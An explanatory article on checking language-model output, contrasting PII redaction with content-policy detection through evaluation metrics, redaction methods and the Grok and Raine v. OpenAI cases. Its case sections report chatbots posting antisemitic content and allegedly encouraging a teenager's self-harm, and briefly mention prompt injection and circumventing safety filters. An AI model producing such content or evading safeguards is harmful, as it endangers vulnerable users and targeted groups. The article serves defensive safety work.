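# Checking what a language model says: redacting personal data and detecting content-policy violations

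## What are PII redaction and content-policy detection?

PII redaction and content-policy detection are response-side checks, which are automated inspections of a large language model's output before or during its delivery to the user. PII (personally identifiable information), or personal data, is information that identifies a living person or that someone could link to one. PII redaction finds such data in a response and removes it. Content-policy detection looks for responses that break the rules on what the model may say, for instance by encouraging self-harm or demeaning a group.

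In an invented example of the difference, a customer tells an online grocer's chatbot that her order has not arrived, that she is miserable about her weight, and that she has hardly eaten since Sunday. In one faulty reply, the chatbot apologises, explains that the driver left her order with another customer, Peter Marsh, and gives his full address so that she can collect it. The reply is kind and practical, but it discloses Mr Marsh's personal data to a stranger. In another faulty reply, the chatbot apologises for the delay and suggests that, since she is unhappy with her weight, she may as well go on not eating. This reply contains no personal data, but it encourages a distressed person to starve herself.

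The reply with the address is a leak because it discloses personal data to someone who should not receive it. A PII redactor is a program meant to catch such leaks. It finds personal data in text and removes it or replaces it with a placeholder. A redactor works on spans, which are continuous stretches of text. Here the spans are Mr Marsh's name and his address.

The reply about food is a policy violation, meaning that what it says or does breaks the content policy. A response classifier, also called a guard model or an output guard, is a model that judges whether a response violates a content policy. Even a perfect redactor would let the reply about food through, just as a classifier trained to detect encouragement of self-harm would miss the address in the other reply. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) scores harm with a rubric under which judges disregard politeness and factual accuracy,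 because a polite response can be as harmful as any other.

### From prompt to user

When a user types a prompt, the application adds the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), earlier turns of the conversation and often documents or records it has looked up. An input check may then inspect the request. The model generates a response, the response-side check inspects it, and the application delivers, alters or withholds the text.

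Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* documents a commercial version of this path, in beta as of May 2026. The industry calls such a check a "guardrail". Input guardrails evaluate the request before the gateway forwards it to the model, and output guardrails evaluate the response before it returns to the client. Another language model performs the evaluation. It receives only the text of the latest message, without the system prompt, earlier turns or tool data, so if the grocer's chatbot had written only "carry on as you are", the evaluator could not have known what the customer was doing.

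The output still needs checking after the prompt has been screened, because the prompt often gives no hint that the response will contain personal data. The grocer's customer asked where her order was, which no sensible filter would stop, and the address came from the shop's own records.

The same prompt can lead to a policy violation from one model but not from another. In *ForeSight* (2026), three judge models assessed the responses of two small open models to the same 550 prompts. They unanimously labelled 159 responses from Llama 3.1 8B as harmful, compared with 9 from Qwen3 8B. A filter that checks only the prompt would give the same result for both models.

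Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, measured the gap on a larger scale. They gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models, had a language model label the 41,944 responses, and compared those labels with the prompts' existing labels. The labels matched for 50.46% of the prompt-response pairs, hardly better than chance. At least one model responded harmfully to 509 of the prompts, but all seven did so for only 18.

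Most of the disagreement, though, came from prompts labelled malicious that received safe replies. The study is therefore stronger evidence that prompt screening rejects safe interactions than that it lets harmful responses through. The labels also account for part of the disagreement, because in two of the four source datasets "malicious" means an attempted prompt injection (text that tries to override the model's instructions), which may not ask for anything harmful. The benefit of reading the response is clearer in the classifiers that the team trained. When four of them were given only the prompt, more than half of the interactions they flagged were safe. When they were also given the response, about two in five were safe.

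### How personal data gets into a response

The first route researchers studied is memory. Language models learn from text scraped off the web, which holds millions of instances of personal information, according to *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026). In 2021 Carlini and colleagues extracted verbatim passages containing names, phone numbers and e-mail addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They needed only to send the model queries, and they later found that larger models memorise more, according to *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026). In 2022 Ippolito and colleagues warned that a filter that blocks every word-for-word copy of the training data still fails if the user asks for the text in a slightly different style.

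Later work has examined how much of this is memory. A model that continues the phrase "please send an email to" will nearly always write something shaped like an address, whether or not the address exists. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) therefore counted only addresses found in the training data. GPT-J-6B, an older open model, was prompted 5,000 times with a blank e-mail header. On average over three runs, the replies contained 374 distinct addresses from the Enron e-mails in the model's training data.

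Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) were more sceptical in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*. They tested three multilingual mGPT models in 32 languages, giving each model the 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) that preceded a real e-mail address or phone number in its training data. The largest model correctly completed 1.08% of the e-mail addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The team then measured how much of each answer already appeared in the prompt. The overlap averaged 90% for the addresses the model got right and 50% for those it got wrong. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. When the team excluded prompts with such cues, the recovery rate fell to almost zero.

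The two results conflict less than they seem to. The 374 addresses are hard to explain as guesses, because a blank header contains no name from which a model could guess an address. Repetition is probably the cause, since memorisation rises with the number of times a text recurs in the training data, and an e-mail archive repeats the same addresses across many messages. The sceptical finding covers only one family of models. Some early figures overstated memorisation by counting good guesses, but models do memorise some personal data. The distinction matters less for a response-side check than for research, because a correctly guessed address exposes its owner just as a memorised one does.

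The remaining routes run through the material that the application gives the model along with the question, and have little to do with training.

- **The user's own prompt.** If a customer types her phone number and the chatbot repeats it to her, nobody has learned anything new. If an employee pastes in a client list and circulates the summary, the response may carry the clients' details to people who should not have them. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to define categories of data that staff never enter, customers' PII among them.
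- **Retrieved documents.** Many applications search a document store and add the passages they find to the prompt, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026), in *RedacBench*, point out that an attacker can use prompt injection to draw private material out of those passages.
- **Tool results.** A chatbot that can query a database or call another program receives whatever comes back, including fields that the user has no right to see. Mr Marsh's address reached the grocer's chatbot in this way, through a delivery record.
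- **Faults that mix users' sessions.** When one system serves many customers, an error can put one person's conversation into another's context. Indusface, a security vendor, calls this cross-user data bleed. The model may be working perfectly at the time, since it is only repeating what the software gave it.

Jeon and colleagues point out that a language model can also reveal private information without copying it. The model can infer a person's profession, state of health or relationships from text that mentions none of them, so its response may reveal something private that no stored record contains.

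A response-side check comes after all of these routes, so it can catch an address wherever it came from. However, it often can't identify whose address it is. Without the customer's record for comparison, it can't distinguish Mr Marsh's address from the customer's own, because both look like personal data.

### Who writes the content policy

A content policy is a written set of rules on what a model may say. The model's developer sets rules for every product built on the model, and the company that runs a particular product, called the operator, adds its own. Both sets of rules would apply to the grocer's chatbot.

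AWS's *Create your guardrail* describes the content rules available in Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running language models. Ready-made filters cover hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct, and operators can adjust the strength of each. Operators can also define denied topics, such as illegal investment advice in a banking assistant, and list exact words to block, such as profanities or competitors' names. Databricks likewise has a built-in template for unsafe content, including self-harm, and lets operators write their own rules in plain language.

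A policy can mix serious harms with commercial preferences. For example, a reply that recommends a rival grocer may break the operator's rules without harming anyone. "Policy violation" is therefore a broader term than "harmful content", and a classifier trained on someone else's list of harms may not cover a particular operator's rules at all. Databricks advises operators to define each trigger narrowly and to include examples that should pass, because vague criteria produce inconsistent decisions.

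### How to count the errors

Studies of both checks often use the same four measures. Suppose the grocer's chatbot writes 1,000 responses, 40 of which violate the content policy, and a response classifier flags 50.

| | Violation | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 940 | 950 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Recall is the share of items that should have been flagged that the check caught, here 30 of 40, or 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a classifier that flagged all 1,000 responses would have an F1 of only 0.08, with perfect recall but 4% precision.

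The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that the check wrongly flagged. Here it is 20 of 960, about 2%. Even at that low rate, two in every five flags are wrong, because acceptable responses vastly outnumber violations. This imbalance is realistic for ordinary models facing a mixture of prompts. In the corpus of Mishra and colleagues, 3.66% of responses were harmful. A false positive rate quoted without the precision can therefore make a classifier look much better than it is.

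Redactors are usually evaluated by counting spans of text. A redactor that finds nine of the ten phone numbers in a response has a recall of 90%, but the tenth person's number stays in the response.

### Separate filters and separate risks

Commercial systems keep the two checks separate. Databricks offers separate templates for PII and unsafe content, and recommends one guardrail for each concern so that operators can tune, audit or disable each separately. On Amazon Bedrock, operators configure sensitive-information filters separately from content filters and denied topics. Systems commonly mask personal data, replacing the span with a placeholder, but block unsafe content by withholding the whole response.

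NIST, the US standards agency, draws a similar distinction. The generative AI profile (AI 600-1) of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) lists twelve risks. The third, "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content", includes recommendations to carry out self-harm. The fourth, "Data Privacy", covers the leakage, unauthorised use and de-anonymisation of personal data. Other categories include material that a content policy might also cover, such as weapons information, false statements and obscene imagery, so the profile supports the distinction without dividing the subject into just two parts.

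The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a widely used list of the ten main security risks in applications built on language models. In the current edition, released on 3 August 2026, OWASP (2026) ranks sensitive information disclosure second. This category is broader than personal data. The corresponding entry in the previous edition, OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure*, also covered business secrets and security credentials. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP compared a vote among practitioners with a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents, and sensitive information disclosure was the only entry on which the two fully agreed.

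Harmful content has no entry of its own in the OWASP list, which SC Media gives in full. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) mentions it as one possible effect of prompt injection, the top-ranked risk. Misinformation, ranked seventh, covers false or unsupported statements that people or other software may act on, which are only part of what content policies forbid. "Improper output handling", ranked tenth, is less relevant than its name suggests, because it concerns software that accepts a model's output without checking it, such as a terminal that obeys control codes hidden in the text. The omission is reasonable in a list of security weaknesses, but a team that worked from the OWASP list alone could build a redactor and no response classifier.

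## How can a response violate policy without containing personal data?

A PII redactor can do its job perfectly and still deliver a response that breaks the content policy. The argument has four steps.

1. A redactor reads a response, finds the spans that identify someone, and replaces them with placeholders. It leaves everything else as it was.
2. Whether the response violates a policy depends on the prompt, the whole response and the policy.
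3. If the response contains no personal data, a perfect redactor finds nothing to replace and returns the text unchanged.
4. The prompt and the policy have not changed either, so every violation in the original response is still there.

Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RSafe*, put the second step formally. They describe a response classifier as a function G, which takes a set of policies S, a prompt p and a response a, and returns a verdict y of "safe" or "unsafe":

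y = G(S, (p, a))

A redactor R takes only the response a as input. When a contains no personal data, R(a) = a, so the verdict is the same before and after redaction, i.e. G(S, (p, R(a))) = G(S, (p, a)).

A change to any one of the three inputs can change the verdict. "Yes, that's fine" is a good answer when a customer asks whether she can pay by card, but a dangerous one when she asks whether she can stop taking her heart tablets. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes a lawsuit over the death of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon. His family alleges that he asked ChatGPT to schedule social media posts to appear after his death, and that it complied. Helping someone schedule posts would be unremarkable in almost any other conversation.

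Whether a sentence violates policy also depends on the rest of the response. A sentence that repeats a racist slogan may be a violation on its own, but not in a history lesson that explains who used the slogan and why it was false. The policy itself matters too. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to download Netflix shows without paying. A classifier whose policies never mention copyright passes the question as safe, but the question is a violation under a policy that covers copyright. A redactor would treat the text the same way in all of these cases.

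Some policy rules do apply to specific spans of text, such as Amazon Bedrock's lists of blocked words. A tool that redacts personal data would still leave these words in, because a swear word doesn't identify anyone.

Real redactors also make mistakes, and a mistake could occasionally remove part of a violation, though operators can't rely on this. For example, if a redactor mistook a drug's name for a surname and masked it, dangerous medical advice might become useless.

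### The four combinations

The grocer's chatbot can produce all four combinations of leak and violation. Many content policies also forbid disclosing personal data, so a leak can itself be a violation. In the table, "violation" refers only to violations on other grounds.

| | No policy violation | Policy violation |
|---|---|---|
| **No leak** | The chatbot says that the order will be an hour late and offers a refund. | The chatbot suggests that a customer who is unhappy with her weight should go on not eating. |
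| **Leak** | The chatbot politely gives the customer Mr Marsh's name and address so that she can collect her order. | The chatbot gives the customer Mr Marsh's name and address, and adds that people of his religion are thieves. |

None of the four cells is empty, so an operator who knows whether a response leaks personal data doesn't thereby know whether it violates policy, and vice versa. The two problems are logically independent, but they may still occur together more often than chance would predict, for example in a product that people use to harass others.

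Masking the personal data in the bottom right-hand cell's reply does not remove the violation. The masked reply hides Mr Marsh's address by telling the customer that her order is with {NAME} at {ADDRESS}, but it still says that people of his religion are thieves.

Masking personal data sometimes also makes a violation less dangerous or removes it. If the chatbot had urged the customer to go to Mr Marsh's house and threaten him, masking his address would reduce the danger by making this harder to do, but the chatbot would still be encouraging a threat. If it had falsely told her that Peter Marsh stole her shopping, masking his name might remove the violation, because a false accusation can't damage the reputation of someone no reader can identify. Even then, the customer might work out who he was from an earlier message.

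### Violations that need no personal data

MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes a list of hazards that many developers use to train and test response classifiers. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, uses twelve categories from that list and words them as descriptions of responses. One is privacy, and of the other eleven, only defamation has to involve an identifiable person.

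**Dangerous instructions** give the reader usable help with causing serious harm. The MLCommons categories cover help with violent crimes, with non-violent crimes such as theft and fraud, and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a response violates policy because it is useful for causing harm, and it may read like a textbook. A general explanation of why a poison is deadly would normally be acceptable, but directions for making and using it would not. The people at risk are mostly outside the conversation, and neither the user nor the chatbot has to name them.

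**Encouragement of self-harm** mainly endangers the user. The MLCommons category includes suicide and eating disorders, so it covers the grocer's reply about not eating. A response can violate policy without giving practical information, because approval alone may influence someone in distress. It may also contain no obvious warning words. Abdelnasser and colleagues note that Arabic speakers may discuss mental health indirectly or through euphemism, which makes harmful exchanges harder to detect.

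A redactor misses **hatred of a group** because a statement about everyone of a particular religion or ethnicity identifies no individual. The response is a violation if it expresses hatred, incites violence or promotes discrimination on the basis of a protected attribute, such as race or religion. It harms members of the group even if they took no part in the conversation, and more of them will see it if the chatbot posts in public.

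**Sexual content** covers three of the twelve categories, which differ in what makes text a violation. Text that depicts or encourages the sexual abuse of children is a violation because it contributes to their exploitation. Text that helps someone commit sexual assault or trafficking endangers potential victims. Sexually explicit text about adults need not involve a crime, and whether it breaks the rules depends on the product and its audience. A publisher of adult fiction may allow passages that a homework assistant must refuse because children use it.

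**Unqualified professional advice** is harmful or unqualified guidance in a regulated field such as medicine, law or finance, given without a proper disclaimer. A missing disclaimer can therefore be part of the violation, and a redactor can't detect that. The person harmed is whoever acts on the advice or someone in their care. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. They argue that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Such a schedule needs doses and dates but no patient's name.

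**Text that breaks an operator's own rules** may be acceptable elsewhere. If a bank banned its chatbot from giving investment advice, a sensible recommendation to buy a particular fund would be a violation, although the same sentence might be fine from a licensed adviser's chatbot. A customer could lose money by following the recommendation, and the bank could have to answer to a regulator.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

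In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted several antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* reports that some responses made sweeping generalisations about people with Jewish surnames. A redactor might have masked a surname in such a post, but the post would still have been hostile towards everyone with a similar name.

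xAI blamed a software update. According to the company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and brought outdated instructions back into use. It ran for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot. The instructions had led Grok to copy the tone and context of posts on X even when those posts were extremist, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

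xAI also said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. If so, safety tests on the model without those instructions could have missed it. A response classifier could have caught the posts whatever had caused them, since it would have judged the finished text. xAI appears to have turned to something of this kind. While the company was removing the posts, Grok's account announced that xAI had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported.

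xAI apologised, said that it had removed the outdated code and restructured the system, and published Grok's new system prompt. The explanation of the cause is the company's own.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, validated Adam's wish to die, gave him information about methods and urged him to hide his thoughts from his family. None of this required ChatGPT to disclose anyone's personal data.

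Unusually, the complaint gives figures from OpenAI's own moderation system. The Raines' lawyers say that the system scored every message and uploaded image for the probability that it contained self-harm, violence or other prohibited material. They allege that it flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The number of flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The lawyers say that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although they could block other material, such as copyrighted text.

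These figures are not a count of violating responses. The lawyers do not specify whether Adam or ChatGPT wrote the flagged messages, and a distressed user's message calls for care but is not a policy violation by the model. More than half of the flagged messages also scored 50% or lower. Still, if the figures are right, the system detected signs of danger many times, and the failure came largely after detection.

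The lawyers also allege that the system missed the last image Adam uploaded, on the day he died, scoring it 0% for self-harm risk despite the months of flagged messages before it. They contrast this with OpenAI documentation that reported an accuracy of up to 99.8% in detecting self-harm content. If that figure is the share of all items the system judged correctly, it reveals little about recall, because most messages are harmless and a classifier can score highly while missing many of the dangerous ones.

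Part of the dispute concerns the content policy itself. According to the complaint, ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, but in May 2024 OpenAI told it to let users feel heard and not to end the conversation. In February 2025, the lawyers say, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. A sympathetic reply that continued the conversation could therefore have broken the original rule but complied with the later ones. Even by the lawyers' account, though, the May 2024 instructions still told ChatGPT not to encourage or enable self-harm, so a reply that encouraged it would have broken them.

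Conversation length also matters. The lawyers cite OpenAI's published tests of how GPT-4o handles requests for self-harm instructions, in which it scored 100% when each test used a single prompt but 73.5% when the conversation had several turns. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges.

OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. In a November 2025 court filing, reported by Carrier Management (2025), the company said his full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use and deliberately worked around its safety filters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects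 ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The family's lawyer disputes this account.

Even if OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals is correct, other replies in the conversations could still have violated policy. A chatbot can recommend a helpline in one reply and encourage self-harm in another, so a response-side check has to evaluate both.

The court rulings so far have been procedural. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a San Francisco Superior Court order of 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped the Raines' suit with eleven others, despite Matthew Raine's opposition, and paused them all until a judge could take charge of the group. By 1 December 2026 there were 33 coordinated suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News. A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service and therefore not subject to the stricter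 standards of product liability law. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December, reports that the families are still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

### Could one filter do both jobs?

An operator might reasonably prefer a single filter for both personal data and harmful text, since one model would be simpler to run than two and suitable models already exist. Llama Guard 4, a response classifier from Meta, labels a response safe or unsafe and names the MLCommons category it falls under. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba, also names a category of harm and adds a third label, "controversial". Since privacy is an MLCommons category, a classifier built on that list can check for both leaks of personal data and other violations.

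Although the two questions are independent, a single program could answer both. Its two labels would still have different definitions. The MLCommons privacy category covers responses that reveal sensitive or non-public information about people without their consent. A redactor searches for any text that identifies someone, including a customer's own address in a message to her, which is personal data but not a leak. The outputs would also differ, because a redactor has to locate the words to mask, and a verdict of "unsafe: privacy" on a whole response doesn't locate them. Nor does the exact position of a phone number help decide whether the response encourages self-harm.

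Combining the labels into one can also hide errors. Suppose a combined filter inspects 1,000 responses, of which 90 leak personal data and 10 others encourage self-harm. If it catches 88 of the leaks but only 2 of the responses encouraging self-harm, its overall detection rate is still 90%.

| | Present | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 90 | 88 | 98% |
| Encouragement of self-harm | 10 | 2 | 20% |
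| All "sensitive content" | 100 | 90 | 90% |

A team that saw only the bottom row would think the filter worked well, even though four in five responses encouraging self-harm had reached users.

A single sensitivity setting causes a similar problem. If the operator made this filter stricter to catch more of the self-harm cases, it would probably also flag more harmless names and numbers.

Different products also need different settings. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives the example of a call centre that removes personal data from summaries of its calls. A summary may need to record that a customer made threats, but it must not include her phone number. A bank's chatbot, by contrast, may need to show a customer her own account details but must not recommend an investment. The same model could serve either business if it returned separate labels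 for personal data and policy violations and let the operator set a threshold for each.

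## How does PII redaction work, and what does it miss?

The hard part of PII redaction is finding the personal data. Card numbers and e-mail addresses have recognisable formats, so simple rules catch most of them. Names are harder to find because they have no fixed format and some, such as "Marsh", are also ordinary words. Redactors therefore range from short lists of rules to language models, and many products combine several methods.

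### Patterns and checksums

The simplest redactors mask any text that matches a regular expression, or regex, which is a pattern that describes a sequence of characters. A regex for e-mail addresses might match a run of letters or digits, followed by an @ sign, a domain name, a full stop and an ending of at least two letters.

A regex can also require particular text nearby. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of patterns for American résumés. The ZIP code pattern accepts a number only after a two-letter state code, so it masks "38103" in "TN 38103" and leaves the state. The date-of-birth pattern requires "DOB" or "Date of birth" before the date, so it doesn't mask employment dates.

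Some identifiers have too little structure for this. A driving licence number could be any nine-digit number, according to the documentation for Presidio, Microsoft's open-source redaction tool. A checksum, which is an arithmetic test built into a number, can rule out many false matches. Most payment cards use the Luhn test:

1. Start at the right-hand end and move left, doubling every second digit. The last digit stays as it is, the one before it doubles, and so on.
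2. If a doubled digit is greater than 9, subtract 9 from it.
3. Add up all the digits, including those that did not double.
4. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

The standard dummy card number, 4111 1111 1111 1111, has sixteen digits, so eight of them double. These are the 4, which becomes 8, and seven of the 1s, which become 2 each:

8 + (7 × 2) = 22

The other eight digits are all 1s and add 8. The total is 30, so the number passes. If someone mistyped the last digit as 2, the total would be 31 and the number would fail. The test catches every single-digit error, which is what its inventor designed it to do.

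The Luhn test is less good at proving that a number belongs to a card. Only one of the ten possible final digits passes for any first fifteen, so a random sixteen-digit number has a one in ten chance of passing. If the grocer used sixteen-digit order numbers, a redactor that relied on the test might mask a tenth of them. A valid card number also may not be anyone's personal data. For example, the Australian bank CBA lists 4111 1111 1111 1111 among the test cards for its payment system.

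Some tools therefore also check the text near a match. Microsoft's *Credit card number* describes data-protection policies that assign low confidence to a number that matches the pattern and passes the checksum, and high confidence if an expiry date or a suitable keyword also appears within 300 characters.

Many identifiers have no checksum. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists checksums for international bank account numbers and UK National Health Service numbers, but Presidio has to recognise US Social Security numbers by pattern and context alone. Patterns are of little use for finding people's names.

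### Named-entity recognition

Named-entity recognition (NER) uses a trained model to find names of people, places and organisations. The model learns from text where annotators have marked names, and it uses the surrounding words as evidence. In "Marsh signed for the parcel", the verb "signed" suggests that Marsh is a person.

Unlike a fixed list of names, an NER model can recognise names that weren't in its training data. However, *PRvL* (2025) says that models trained on two common collections, CoNLL-2003 and OntoNotes, generalise poorly to other domains. For example, a model trained on news stories may struggle with the lists, abbreviations and fragments in a chatbot's output.

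Yashwant and colleagues found two such errors in spaCy, an open-source language-processing library. It sometimes treated "jack" in "pallet jack", a warehouse tool, as a person, or extended a name past a line break into the address below. The team added a rule that ended every name at the line break and a stop-list of words that could not be part of a name. They say every project needs its own stop-list.

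### Combining the methods

Presidio combines patterns, named-entity recognition (NER) and context words. Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer* describes how it runs a set of recognisers over the text, each responsible for one or more types of personal data. A recogniser returns the type, the start and end of the span, and a confidence score. In one Microsoft example, a simple number recogniser searches "I live in 510 Broad st." and returns "510" as a number from character 10 to character 13, with a score of 0.5.

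Presidio then searches for context words that support the match. For instance, the word "phone" beside a string of digits can raise the match's score. The operator sets the minimum score that counts as a detection. The default context feature handles only single words, so using a two-word clue such as "sort code" would require extending it.

Yashwant and colleagues compared Presidio with a regex-only redactor and two hybrids. They generated 100 synthetic résumés containing 900 items of personal data, along with 600 business terms that a redactor should leave alone. All four redactors received the résumé owner's name and masked it wherever it appeared.

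| Design | Personal data caught | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Regex only | 88.9% | 0.20 ms |
| Presidio, with extra patterns | 100% | 37.59 ms |
| Presidio for names, regex for the rest | 100% | 30.23 ms |
| spaCy for names, regex for the rest | 100% | 13.48 ms |

The regex-only design missed one item in each résumé, the reference's name. It caught the reference's phone number because the number had a standard format. All four designs kept all 600 business terms.

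The test gives good evidence about speed. A typical call to the language model took 9,120 ms, and even Presidio added only 0.41% to that. Presidio took about five seconds to load, but a service that keeps running loads it only once.

The perfect scores are much weaker evidence because all the résumés followed the same layout, the 100 references shared five names, and the stop-list already contained the word that would have caused over-redaction. Yashwant and colleagues expect all the designs to miss some items in real text. They also tested text going into a model, not its responses.

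Their rule for the résumé's owner could still be useful for redacting output, perhaps in reverse. If the grocer's software gave the redactor the customer's name and address, the redactor could leave those visible and mask everyone else's. This would help it tell Mr Marsh's address from hers.

### Token classifiers and OpenAI's Privacy Filter

A token classifier assigns a label to every token in a text. OpenAI released one called Privacy Filter in April 2026, and anyone can download it and run it on a laptop. The model card (OpenAI, 2026) describes its design.

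Privacy Filter began as a generative language model, which predicts each token from those before it. OpenAI replaced the part that predicts the next token with one that predicts a privacy label. It also changed the attention mechanism so that the model could use text on both sides of a token. In each layer, a token draws directly on up to 128 tokens on each side.

The model has eight categories: people's names, addresses, e-mail addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Most of the definitions concern private people, so a date, for instance, should count only if it identifies one, as a date of birth might.

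Each of the eight categories has four position labels. B marks the beginning of a span, I the inside, E the end, and S a single-token span. Tokens outside any span are labeled O, which brings the total to 33 labels. The position labels let the software separate two adjacent names.

Suppose the grocer's chatbot writes "Peter Marsh lives at 14 Elm Road." If each word and the full stop count as one token, the correct labels are as follows.

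| Token | Label |
|---|---|
| Peter | B-person |
| Marsh | E-person |
| lives | O |
| at | O |
| 14 | B-address |
| Elm | I-address |
| Road | E-address |
| . | O |

The software then replaces each span with its category, giving "{PERSON} lives at {ADDRESS}."

The model scores all 33 labels for each token. Choosing the highest-scoring label each time can produce an impossible sequence. For example, "Elm" can also mean a tree, so the model may score it highest as ordinary text even when it is part of an address. The following probabilities are invented and cover only the most likely labels for the address.

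| Token | Address label | O |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.7 (B) | 0.3 |
| Elm | 0.4 (I) | 0.6 |
| Road | 0.8 (E) | 0.2 |

The highest scores give B, O, E. That sequence is invalid, since a span can't begin, stop being a span and then end. Privacy Filter avoids this with constrained Viterbi decoding, which finds the best-scoring sequence that obeys the rules. With these labels, only two sequences are valid:

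- B, I, E: 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.224
- O, O, O: 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.036

The first has the higher score, so the redactor masks the whole address, including "Elm".

With 33 labels and eight tokens, there are more than a trillion possible label sequences, too many to score one by one. The Viterbi algorithm goes through the text token by token, keeping only the best sequence so far for each final label. It can discard the rest because none of them could later outscore the kept sequence with the same final label.

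An operator can balance precision against recall with the decoder's six settings, which make it easier or harder to start, continue or end a span. Suppose a strict setting cut the score of any sequence that starts a span to a tenth. The sequence that marks the address would then score 0.0224, less than the 0.036 for the sequence that marks no address, and the redactor would leave the address in the response. This setting would cause fewer false alarms but more leaks. The real decoder adds scores rather than multiplying probabilities, but the effect is the same.

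### How accurate is Privacy Filter?

OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on three outside datasets. PII-Masking-300k contains synthetic texts in six European languages. CredData contains code, some of it with passwords or access keys that developers left in by mistake. SPY contains synthetic legal questions and medical consultations.

| Test | Precision (tokens) | Recall (tokens) | F1 (tokens) | F1 (spans) |
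|---|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k, baseline | 0.940 | 0.980 | 0.960 | 0.926 |
| PII-Masking-300k, corrected | 0.968 | 0.981 | 0.974 | 0.942 |
| CredData, baseline | 0.747 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.617 |
| CredData, corrected | 0.750 | 0.965 | 0.844 | 0.624 |
| SPY, before fine-tuning | 0.414 | 0.795 | 0.545 | not given |
| SPY, after training on 10% of its training data | 0.963 | 0.960 | 0.962 | not given |

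OpenAI calculated the headline score of 0.960 after using fixed rules to repair some of the publisher's labels in the dataset. For the corrected score, it used another of its models, GPT-5.4, to review the spans that Privacy Filter had flagged but the dataset had not labelled. GPT-5.4 classified about 10,000 of them as real personal data, and OpenAI stopped counting those as errors. People checked 100 of these decisions and agreed with every one.

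The correction could only raise the score. OpenAI tried the same review on spans that Privacy Filter had missed, but people agreed with only 85% of the decisions, so it did not change those labels. The increase to 0.974 therefore comes almost entirely from better precision. The dataset probably has missing labels, but 0.974 is a favourable estimate.

The credential results depend heavily on how they are scored. Token scores give credit for part of a span, while span scores require the exact start and end. If Privacy Filter masked "Elm Road" but left "14", it would get two tokens right and the span wrong. On CredData it found 96.5% of the secret tokens but often put the boundaries in the wrong place, so the span F1 was about 0.62. A quarter of the tokens it flagged weren't secrets.

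The low score on SPY is partly due to how the dataset defines what to mask. SPY labels only information about the person asking the question, so when Privacy Filter masked another person's name, the test counted it as an error, although a chatbot's redactor might be right to mask it. Training on 1% of the SPY training set raised F1 to 0.879, and 10% raised it to 0.962, as the model quickly learned the dataset's definition. Real medical and legal questions are more varied than synthetic ones, so an operator may not get the same gain from so few examples.

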